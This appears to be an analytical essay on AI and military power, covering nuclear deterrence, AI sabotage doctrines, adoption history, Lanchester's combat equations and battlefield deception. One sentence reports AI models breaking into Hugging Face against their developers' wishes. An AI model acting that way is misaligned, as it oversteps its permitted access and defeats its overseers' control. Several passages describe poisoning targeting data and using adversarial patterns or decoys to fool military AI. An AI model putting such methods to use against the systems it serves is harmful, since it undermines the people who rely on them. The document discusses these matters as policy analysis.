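These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each launcher's fate is independent of the others'. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A has compromised B's command network so badly that no launcher can fire. The chance of no retaliation then rises from 37 to 68 per cent. If A had only a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance of no retaliation would rise from almost zero to 50 per cent. One shared failure could help A more than years of missile improvements. It therefore matters a great deal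 whether B's crews have orders for what to do when they lose contact.

Shared failures can also ruin A's attack. Suppose A relies on one AI system for all its targeting. The system finds every launcher 99 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent of the time B's decoys cause it to miss them all. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives rises from 37 to 99 per cent. But when the attack fails, A faces all 100 launchers instead of one or two. A also can't check whether the chance of failure is 1 per cent or closer to 20, because nobody can test a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake everything on an AI system's output indicating that it had found all of China's weapons.

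### The older debate about counterforce

Strategists argued about "counterforce", an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, long before modern AI. In 2006, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that they have since renewed the warning. According to Pimpale, they found in 2017 that missiles had become far more accurate than in the Cold War. More accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads and produce little or no fallout, so a counterforce attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Pimpale fears that leaders would find such an attack easier to contemplate.

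Academics usually reply that the comparison of forces hardly matters unless the attacker can be very confident of destroying all of the enemy's weapons. Even if only 10 per cent of Russia's weapons got through, the United States would suffer a catastrophe. The rival view, known as damage limitation, has long been US government policy. Its supporters think that losing twenty cities would be far worse than losing two, so the ability to destroy most of an enemy's weapons is worth having.

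I think a leader's decision to strike first depends largely on what they believe will happen if they don't. In peacetime, the alternative is no nuclear war, so the prospect of even one enemy missile surviving is a strong reason not to attack. But if a leader is convinced that the enemy is about to launch 300 missiles, an attack that leaves the enemy with three may seem better than waiting. AI could therefore make a crisis much more dangerous without making a surprise attack in peacetime attractive. Fearon also considers mutual fear in a crisis the more likely danger.

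### War before the advantage exists

B can only respond to a threat it notices. It would see A launching thousands of interceptors, but it might not see A getting better at interpreting satellite images it already collects. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than other states can adapt. B might fear that it is already too late to adapt, and this fear could cause a war even if A's new capability doesn't work.

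*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) identifies three things that B would be unsure about: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether A is on track to get one, and whether A would use it to threaten B's survival. Suppose B's leaders give each a 60 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are. They then see a 22 per cent chance of disaster. If they also think that an attack would work and that falling under A's control would be five times as bad as fighting now, they should attack whenever the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent, so they should attack in this case even if their beliefs are wrong.

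There are good reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over ostensibly harmless research. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an intelligence explosion visibly under way would make an attack more likely. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the Perry World House collection, compares a China about to lose the race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of desperation. He also suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop the technology first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

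Short of war, B could protect its deterrent by preparing to launch on warning of an attack or by letting junior officers decide when to fire, but either would make accidents more likely. It might also hand more of the decision to AI. Several states have promised to keep a human in the loop, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that these promises have no agreed definitions or means of enforcement.

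### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to stabilise the AI race through "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of mutual assured destruction in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. Sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this threat already exists and want states to make it more predictable, for example by agreeing on how escalation would work and building data centres far from cities.

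One problem is knowing when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but Lonergan points out that a state may have no reliable sign that a rival is close to superintelligence. If it acts too early, it starts a conflict over ordinary research, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have AI good enough to protect itself.

It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. American AI companies have many data centres and can keep copies of their models. Mueller doubts that the government could easily make such a large private industry vulnerable, even if it wanted to. By contrast, neither side had to choose to be vulnerable to nuclear attack, because missiles are hard to defend against.

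Retaliation in kind may also fail to deter the state that is behind. If B has little to lose in AI and A has a lot, B might welcome an exchange that damages both programmes. A would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage, and the conflict could spread well beyond data centres. MAIM seems more convincing to me as a description of what a frightened state might try than as a way to keep the peace.

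*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of these threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) focuses on resilience. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces, however fast the technology advances. That strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's AI.

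### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. In the earlier example, A wouldn't have to convince B completely. If B's leaders thought the chance that A would misuse its advantage was 40 per cent instead of 60, their estimate of the risk of disaster would fall from 22 to 14 per cent, and they would no longer attack.

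But an aggressive state would make the same promises. Patell and Guest show that spending money on peaceful gestures wouldn't help, because a state that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack than a peaceful state does, so it would spend the money too. A public promise puts a state's reputation at stake, but a state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation. Leaders also change, so B would have to trust people who aren't yet in office.

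A better signal would penalize a country only if it broke its promise not to attack. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But this would deter an attack only if the chips were worth more to the United States than world domination, and the United States might be strong enough to take them back. Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and AI models that refuse to help with aggression. Rivals would then need proof that no secret model existed without those limits, and even a model that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries with military uses.

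More modest steps are available now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more say over first strikes. Patell and Guest admit that each would probably be inadequate alone. They think a combination might be enough if rivals are unsure what the United States can do, but that restraint would be very hard to prove if everyone knew the country was about to gain overwhelming power.

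Both sides could also agree to stop racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a game-theory model, that a pause can serve each state's own interests if losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. In the model, a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. If nuclear deterrence holds, it may therefore weaken the case for racing by limiting that advantage.

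### Taiwan's chip factories

China could hold back American AI without attacking the United States by destroying the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that export controls make such an attack more attractive, because China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone while it needs TSMC's chips and would lose much less by destroying the factories if it couldn't get them. If AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei has suggested, Thompson thinks China's best move would be to destroy the factories so that nobody gets advanced AI.

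The first part of this argument is persuasive. Controls remove one reason for China not to attack, and the better they work, the more China has to fear from an American lead. But China would still risk a war with the United States, and that risk could easily outweigh the other considerations. Destroying TSMC would also leave the chips already in American data centres intact. If software improvements alone can drive an intelligence explosion, an attack on the factories would have to come well before it started, when China's leaders would be least certain that they needed to act.

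Thompson would instead let China buy more chips, though he admits that this would probably bring Chinese autonomous weapons much sooner. The choice is partly between a China that is further behind in AI and has more reason to attack Taiwan, and one that is closer to the United States and has more to lose from a war.

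## Why might AI be important but not decisive?

Nuclear weapons limit what a state can gain from better AI, but most states don't have any, and those that do have fought many wars without using them. AI could still decide wars fought without nuclear weapons, but there are four main reasons to doubt that it will. Armed forces may take decades to make full use of a new technology. Better predictions may be of little use without good data and sound judgment. The effectiveness of weapons may depend on how well an army organises itself around them. The outcome of long wars may depend on factories, stockpiles and the will to keep fighting.

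In each case, something other than AI is in short supply. Sufficiently capable AI might provide it by doing the work of engineers, exercising judgment, redesigning armies or running factories. That was mostly speculation when scholars made several of these arguments between 2018 and 2021, but it is less so now.

### Electricity and the long wait for results

Electricity is the best-studied case of slow adoption. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traced its spread through armies and navies from the 1870s. Factories gained little from electricity until engineers gave each machine its own motor, which made it possible to rearrange the work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamo.

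Armed forces were also slow to adopt electrical technology. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, but the German air force didn't have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even experts couldn't tell where electricity would matter most. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did much to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

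Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia's army tried to electrify without such an industry. It trained scientists, paid for research and made electric mines good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the First World War cut off the parts it imported. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the know-how to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

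Ding and Dafoe tested whether Russia failed simply because it was poor or badly run by looking at submarines, which had few civilian uses and needed a narrower set of skills. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, including some as good as any abroad. The test is sensible, but it compares only two countries, and even the submarines depended on German engines.

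Horowitz suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that general-purpose technology might help weaker states catch up. If military AI is similar to commercial AI, companies around the world will copy it and the gap between armed forces will narrow. He also considered the possibility that the most important military systems, such as software that manages a whole battle, will have no civilian counterpart and be harder to copy. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is much easier than using it well, just as buying one dynamo did little to electrify an army.

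In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Germany had the top chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread chemical processes and machine tools through more of its industries and became the leading economy. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses adopted computers faster, and this led to the productivity boom of the 1990s. Ding attributes much of the difference to training large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

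*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate with Ding about his book. David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, partly because it had far fewer people but more because of its culture and politics, including its unwillingness to reform its economy. Ding answers the population point by noting that Japan's total output peaked at 71 per cent of America's, a higher share than China's now. Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread. That is a fair criticism of the theory as a guide to policy, though few people now doubt that AI has many uses.

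If AI follows electricity's timetable, its greatest military effects will come around the 2050s, four decades after the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe expect most of these effects to come from improvements in areas like logistics, intelligence and communications, rather than from autonomous weapons. On that timetable, a state that took the lead in AI in 2030 would get little benefit from its lead in a war in 2031. But under their theory, AI could still decide a rivalry over several decades, because a country that adopted AI more widely than its rivals every year could end up far ahead.

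Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important doubt about the timetable by asking whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own spread. Unlike a dynamo, which couldn't train electricians, an AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a supply database and then help the staff use it. The Firefox developers who used Mythos Preview to fix security bugs didn't need decades to benefit from it.

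The Pentagon is already using AI. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that American forces used AI to help prioritise targets and assemble strike packages in the war with Iran. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a project called GenAI.mil gives military personnel wide access to leading models, including Gemini and Grok.

These are early uses, like navies' use of radio in combat in 1904. Still, the 2050s now look late for AI's main effects. Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that general-purpose technologies have been taking less time to pay off. If AI took half as long as electricity, its main effects would come in the early 2030s. The case for a long delay has weakened most for work on computers, where a shortage of engineers used to slow progress. It is much stronger for ships and power grids, which people have to rebuild, and AI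 won't necessarily make captains more willing to take orders from shore.

### Better predictions and scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. "Prediction" means filling in missing information, so recognising a tank in a photograph counts. "Judgment" means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect judgment to become more valuable as AI makes prediction easier, just as people want more butter when bread gets cheaper.

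Suppose an AI model estimates the chance that a truck is carrying missiles rather than civilians. One commander thinks that hitting civilians would be 9 times as bad as hitting the missiles would be good, so she should fire only if the chance of missiles is above 90 per cent. Another thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he should fire only above 99 per cent.

| Model's estimate that the truck carries missiles | Commander who says 9 times as bad | Commander who says 99 times as bad |
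|---|---|---|
| 60% | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| 95% | Fire | Hold fire |
| 99.9% | Fire | Fire |

Better prediction makes judgment more important up to a point, and then less important. If a model's predictions are never more than 60 per cent certain, commanders with different values will make the same decision. At 95 per cent, their values determine whether they fire, but at 99.9 per cent they agree again. The economics behind the argument also has limits. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found that prediction and judgment complement each other as long as judgment isn't too difficult. In complex situations, the effect depends heavily on whether better predictions allow automated decisions.

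Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI predictions in war will usually be far from perfect, because data are sparse and the enemy tries to corrupt them. They expect AI to do best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They expect people to keep their advantage in strategy and command, where data are scarce and goals are unclear. Targeting can be dangerous to automate even when the goal is clear, because a weapon with poor data may hit civilians or friendly troops. Intelligence analysts often have too much data and no obvious way to tell what matters.

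The argument draws on earlier military automation, which took over some human tasks but created more human work in others. Industrial armies had machines to move troops and deliver firepower, but their weapons were inaccurate, so they relied on large forces and heavy fire. Guided weapons later let smaller forces hit the same targets, but those forces needed far more information and coordination, which led to larger headquarters and better-educated staff.

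If the same thing happens with AI, Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars could become longer and less decisive. An enemy who can't beat a targeting system will try to change the problem it has to solve, perhaps by poisoning its data, hiding among civilians so that every strike causes an outcry, or using disinformation to divide the other side's allies. Armies already compete this way. NDU Press (2026) says that Russia and Ukraine both use analytics in drone warfare, and that a wider race to degrade rivals' analytics is accelerating.

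In 2020, Goldfarb and Lindsay could say that recent progress in AI came from better prediction and not from automating the human mind. That part of their argument is now dated, because AI agents plan and carry out long pieces of work. But some of the agents' most impressive results are in areas where the original argument would predict success. A researcher can check whether an attack on a cipher works, and a programmer can check whether a repair has fixed a bug. Commanders rarely get such clear answers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were skilled enough to get in, but their developers had not wanted them to.

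AI also influences human judgment without formally replacing it. The opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that AI systems increasingly filter the information and options that reach commanders. A general who chooses among three plans makes less of the decision if software has already discarded forty others. This weakens the claim that people supply the judgment, although it doesn't show that the software's choices are good.

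Goldfarb and Lindsay, citing the sociologist Anthony King's work on command, list a commander's main tasks as defining the mission, managing operations and motivating people. AI can already help manage operations, and it may soon do much of that work. Motivation would matter less in a force of mostly machines. But defining the mission includes deciding how many deaths are acceptable and when to make peace. A government could hand those decisions to a model, but allies and voters might refuse to accept the results. The need for human skill in war probably limits AI less than it used to, but people will still disagree about what a war is for.

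*Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) predicts that AI will replace humans much more completely. In wars after 2030, AI would control operations entirely, at least in the "most crucial and decisive early engagements", and any military that insisted on keeping humans in the loop would lose. This is plausible for fights that last seconds, such as stopping a swarm of incoming drones. It could be true of a whole war if the first engagements leave the loser unable to go on. Otherwise the loser has time to change tactics, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument applies again.

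### Why organisation matters

In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. The Germans overwhelmed the British and French by using them in a new way, with fast tank units that didn't have to wait for soldiers on foot. Military analysts call the way an army uses its troops and weapons "force employment". It is central to Biddle's work, including his finding that American bombing in Afghanistan depended on competent ground troops. Soldiers who spread out, use cover and coordinate with their artillery can survive weapons that would destroy a careless army.

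CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI through the concept of a "revolution in military affairs", a change so great that it makes older ways of fighting obsolete. A revolution has four components:

1. The underlying technology advances.
2. Armed forces build it into their weapons and other systems.
3. They find new ways to fight with those systems.
4. They reorganise their units to suit the new way of fighting.

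The concept comes from Soviet writings of the 1980s about American precision weapons. Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it and insisted that technology only makes a revolution possible. CSET found rapid but uneven progress on the technology and some new systems in the United States and China. It found little sign of new ways to fight, and neither country had changed its military organisation because of AI. That assessment predates the war with Iran, so it doesn't show how much has changed since.

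Reorganising is hard even for a rich state that knows what it wants. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers as mobile airfields and failed. In his theory of "adoption capacity", Horowitz argues that new methods spread more slowly when they cost more and disrupt an organisation more. Software that sorts drone footage is easier to accept than a drone that replaces fighter pilots, because the software threatens nobody's career. The US Navy tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, but put its money into a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft.

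On this argument, adding AI to existing units should bring modest gains until someone works out a better way to use it, and the first country to do so could gain a great deal. Germany beat France in 1940 with technology that both sides had, and an army that reorganised around AI might likewise beat one with equally good models. The importance of organisation is therefore a good reason to doubt that the country with the best model will win, but AI could still decide a campaign.

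AI might also help armies reorganise. Al Habtoor Research Centre describes a Pentagon project called Ender's Foundry, which is meant to speed up simulations and get feedback from troops to software developers faster. Another project, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into a usable weapon in a few hours instead of several years. This is still a goal, and it is more plausible for software than for weapons that have to be manufactured. AI agents would make some reforms easier because a commander could rearrange a thousand of them without retraining anyone or blocking anyone's promotion.

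The harder problem is that the people who would lose from a reform can often stop it. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to make the US Navy rely on radio. An AI system could have designed a better fleet in 1905, but the admirals could have ignored its design. There are signs of a similar delay today. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thinks the department has long underused AI. They also call for new doctrine specifying where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decisions. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the US Army's academy at West Point, warns that technology without doctrine "creates vulnerability".

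AI makes it much easier to devise new ways of fighting and test them in simulations, so the difficulty of doing this is now a weaker reason to doubt that AI will be decisive. But simulations can't remove all of the uncertainty. A general may see a new formation win ten thousand simulated battles and still not know whether the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. Adopting new ways of fighting also still depends on politics, and a country that fears defeat may adopt them much faster than one that thinks it is already winning.

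### Factories, stockpiles and will

Germany won the campaign of 1940 but lost the war, which many historians attribute largely to the Allies' capacity for mass production. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Ding and Dafoe describe a similar surge in the First World War, when Britain started with 154 aeroplanes and was making 30,000 a year by the end. Better tactics can win the first campaign, but if the loser survives, the outcome of the war may depend on which side can replace its losses.

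Suppose State A has 10,000 drones and builds 1,000 a month. State B has only 5,000 but builds 3,000 a month. If each uses up 3,000 a month, A runs out after five months and B never does. AI could change this in several ways:

| What AI does for A | A's monthly use | A's monthly output | When A runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,000 | 1,000 | After 5 months |
| Makes each drone twice as effective | 1,500 | 1,000 | After 20 months |
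| Makes each drone three times as effective | 1,000 | 1,000 | Never |
| Triples production | 3,000 | 3,000 | Never |

If A's drones are only twice as effective, B has more than a year and a half to copy the improvement before A runs out. If B does so after 12 months, A has 4,000 drones left, must go back to using 3,000 a month to keep up, and runs out in month 14. A moderate lead in AI therefore only postpones A's defeat, though a very large one would prevent it. If the long-war argument is right, AI will have its greatest effect early in a war, before the slower side can adapt, unless the leader's advantage is huge or its factories improve too.

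AI may also make factories more important in war. Horowitz explains that armed forces have preferred small numbers of expensive, high-quality machines since the Second World War. Coordinated swarms of cheap drones could make those machines vulnerable. If both sides have similar software, each has a reason to seek an advantage in numbers. That would favour the state that can make the most drones, even if another state has slightly better AI.

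The best answer to the long-war argument is that AI could run the factories. Ding and Dafoe themselves expect AI to affect military power partly by making industry more productive, and they complain that scholars rarely discuss this. They cite Michael Beckley's research on hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively. If AI tripled A's output, A could keep fighting indefinitely without any improvement in its drones, and the long-war argument would then help explain why AI was decisive.

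So far, the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence that AI can write software. Foreign Policy predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work such as logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations. Agents that order spare parts at the right time could keep more aircraft flying, which would help a lot in a long war. But they can't make parts without metal, machine tools and electricity. America's total use of fuel and electricity rose by 46 per cent between 1939 and 1944. AI might reduce this demand or help to build power stations faster, but a country at war would have to do this while its enemy bombed its power stations.

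These physical limits matter less if a war is short. France fell in about six weeks, long before American factories could make a difference. A state with an overwhelming advantage in AI might likewise win before its rival could mobilise, especially if it wanted something small that it could seize and hold. Big stockpiles help prevent this by giving a country time to get its factories going, and a state without the best AI can stockpile in advance.

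A country's will to fight is harder to measure than its production. Horowitz points out that AI can reduce casualties for democracies by putting fewer soldiers at risk, and that it appeals to autocrats who don't trust their people to fight. Countries with small populations, such as Australia, could use machines to make up for a shortage of recruits. AI could therefore help a government keep fighting an unpopular war. If both sides gained equally, wars might simply last longer.

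AI might also help a state break its enemy's will. Some Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI would help dominate an adversary's psychology and perception of events. CSET treats this as long-term thinking rather than an existing capability. Propaganda might turn people against a war they already doubt, but it would be less likely to persuade them to accept an occupation.

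## What do combat models and military exercises show?

The doubts that AI will be decisive rest mostly on history, where many things change at once. In a combat model or an exercise, analysts can change one factor and hold the others steady. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, applies this approach to AI and divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

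ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes research on what happens to war once AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. This assumption is generous but useful, because a smarter model won't solve a problem that remains even when both sides have unlimited intelligence. The research concludes that US forces should look for uses of AI that rely on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

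### Cheap drones and the square law

For quantity against quality, Burdette and colleagues used equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Take two air forces that have A and B aircraft left. Each of A's aircraft destroys *a* enemy aircraft a minute on average, and each of B's destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Multiplying the first equation by aA and the second by bB makes both right-hand sides equal to −abAB. So aA² and bB² fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle. The side that starts with the larger value therefore still has aircraft when the other has none.

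Under Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units. The number is squared because a force with twice as many aircraft fires twice as many shots, and the enemy must also destroy twice as many aircraft to defeat it.

In RAND's main example, 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 simpler drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, which 900 drones would match exactly. The strength of 950 drones is 950², or 902,500, so the drones destroy all 300 fighters, losing about 646 aircraft and having √92,500, or about 304, left.

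The factor of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs could offset that advantage. Burdette and colleagues suspect that nine to one is about as large an advantage in quality as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence for a general limit, especially if AI speeds up weapons research as much as some people expect.

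Large numbers of combat aircraft have usually been too expensive. According to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, the American defence official Norman Augustine found in 1979 that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the whole US defence budget would buy one aircraft. Robotic fighters can cost less because they need no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and a military can store them for years like missiles. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. These savings are the case for "affordable mass", which means large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems that a military can accept losing.

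The square law also limits the advantage from better AI. If State A's software makes each of its drones twice as effective, State B can match it by having 41 per cent more drones than State A (√2 times as many).

### Does air combat follow the square law?

Lanchester also proposed a linear law, under which strength is effectiveness times numbers. It fits a series of duels or unaimed long-range fire. Under this law, 300 fighters that are nine times as lethal as drones are equal in strength to 2,700 drones. Against 950 drones, the fighters would destroy them all and have about 194 left.

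Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested which law fits real air battles. If the square law holds, the side with more aircraft should get a better ratio of kills to losses. In the Battle of Britain, the force ratio explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the loss ratio, and results for the Pacific air war were similar.

They also estimated the exponent to apply to each side's numbers, which is two for both sides under the square law and one under the linear law. They got 1.3 for the Luftwaffe and 0.8 for the Royal Air Force, and in the Pacific 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese. Doubling its aircraft would therefore have made the Luftwaffe about 2.5 times as strong, not four times as the square law predicts.

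This matters a great deal for affordable mass. The table combines RAND's two figures, ninefold lethality and a 4.7-fold difference in price, though they come from different pairs of aircraft. In the middle row, both sides have the highest exponent that Horwood and colleagues found in those two campaigns.

| Power to which numbers are raised | Drones needed to draw with 300 fighters | Cost of the drones as a share of the fighters' cost |
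|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 900 | 64% |
| 1.3 | About 1,630 | 115% |
| 1 (linear law) | 2,700 | 191% |

The drones are cheaper only if the exponent is above about 1.4, so RAND's argument for mass depends on the square law at least as much as on the price of drones. If the gap in quality were only four to one, the drones would be cheaper even under the linear law.

The Battle of Britain data are also flawed because they combine all the fights in a day, which probably hides some of the difference between attacker and defender. The best records come from Vietnam, where Horwood and colleagues had figures for individual encounters between January 1965 and July 1967. American losses didn't depend significantly on how many aircraft either side sent. North Vietnamese losses against F-4 fighters rose with the numbers on both sides, so the North Vietnamese did best by sending few aircraft and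 avoiding big fights.

Small forces can also succeed without shooting down many aircraft. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina had roughly ten times as many aircraft as Britain had Sea Harriers. The British sent the Harriers out in pairs, and Argentine pilots who realised that a pair had detected them often dropped their bombs and fuel tanks and went home. Lanchester's equations model only losses, so they leave out attacks abandoned in this way.

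*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, describes programmes such as Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to acquire uncrewed systems it can accept losing, as a bet that smaller and cheaper systems are critical against China. The Harriers show that a weapon can succeed by frightening the enemy into abandoning a mission. Smaller and cheaper systems could lack this effect, because a cheap drone may not be frightening enough.

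Numbers still matter. In the first half of 1944 the Luftwaffe destroyed 2,216 aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010, so losses in the fighting were roughly even. But it was short of fuel and pilots and had to fight on several fronts, while the Americans went from about 50,000 effective combat sorties in Europe in 1943 to 560,000 in 1944. The larger force won by outlasting the enemy, much as in the earlier examples of long wars, and the square law had little to do with the result.

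AI drones might fit the square law better than Spitfires did. The law assumes that every aircraft can always find a target and switch to another as soon as it destroys the first. Human pilots in a crowded sky can't do that, but drones that share data and carry long-range missiles might. If so, estimates based on old battles understate the value of a swarm, though nobody has the combat data to check.

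The equations seem to describe land combat even less well, and Lanchester didn't think they applied to it. The Dupuy Institute cites several studies in which the equations failed to reproduce real land battles, and complains that some US military simulations use them anyway. In 1991 Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant, warned that the Pentagon had built many of its models on a "base of sand", because so little research existed on how combat works.

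Before the 1991 Gulf War, Pentagon wargames reportedly predicted tens of thousands of American casualties, far more than actually occurred. In 2018, three US Army analysts replied to the Dupuy Institute that military simulations follow strict standards. But the institute's president, Chris Lawrence, had counted only five models tested against real battles by 1997, and he doubted that much had changed since.

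RAND's example still helps explain why a modest lead in quality might not be enough, but it's a poor basis for predicting that 950 drones would win.

### Hiding from a machine that sees everything

A swarm has to find its targets before it can destroy them, and many people expect AI to make hiding almost impossible. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, who foresees a world that is "becoming one giant sensor".

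Burdette and colleagues think AI may thicken the fog of war. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that plans deception as other software plans attacks. It would move decoys, generate fake radio traffic and send troops out when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces if that would confuse the enemy further. Famous deceptions such as the phantom armies before D-Day often relied on talented amateurs, and AI could make such work routine. Opinio Juris reports that developers are already building generative AI tools that fake messages, voices and electronic signatures.

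The finder has to combine reports from many sensors, which RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) identified as a weakness. The version in War on the Rocks lists radar satellites, drone cameras and selfies on social media as sources, and predicts that most of the data will be irrelevant, noisy or false.

If two sensors each report ten objects in a valley, there are about 3.6 million ways to match one list to the other. A third sensor that also reports ten objects raises this to about 13 trillion. Computers can quickly find the best match between two lists, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more. Mathematicians call such problems NP-hard, and Burdette and colleagues argue that no amount of computing power guarantees an answer in time.

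That part of the argument is weaker than it seems, because a commander needs a good answer rather than the best possible one, and approximate methods often find one quickly. Missing information is a bigger obstacle. If a decoy looks exactly like a launcher to every sensor, even a superintelligence can't use those readings to tell which is which.

Even imperfect decoys can be effective. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and 90 decoys, and the enemy's AI classifies 90 per cent of objects correctly. The AI will flag 9 launchers and 9 decoys as targets, so half of the missiles fired at them will hit decoys. If the army puts out 990 decoys, the AI will flag 9 launchers and 99 decoys, and only one missile in twelve will hit a launcher. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99 per cent would bring the share that hit launchers back to half. The result depends on whether decoys get cheaper faster than sensors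 get better, and a state with worse AI could win that contest by building more decoys.

Deceiving image-recognition software looks less promising. Academics have shown that carefully designed patterns can make the software miss an object, but a separate RAND report found that these patterns are hard to use in the field because the hider needs to know a lot about the software. Combining different kinds of sensors also makes the patterns less effective. The report adds that simpler methods, such as camouflage netting, are often cheaper and work better.

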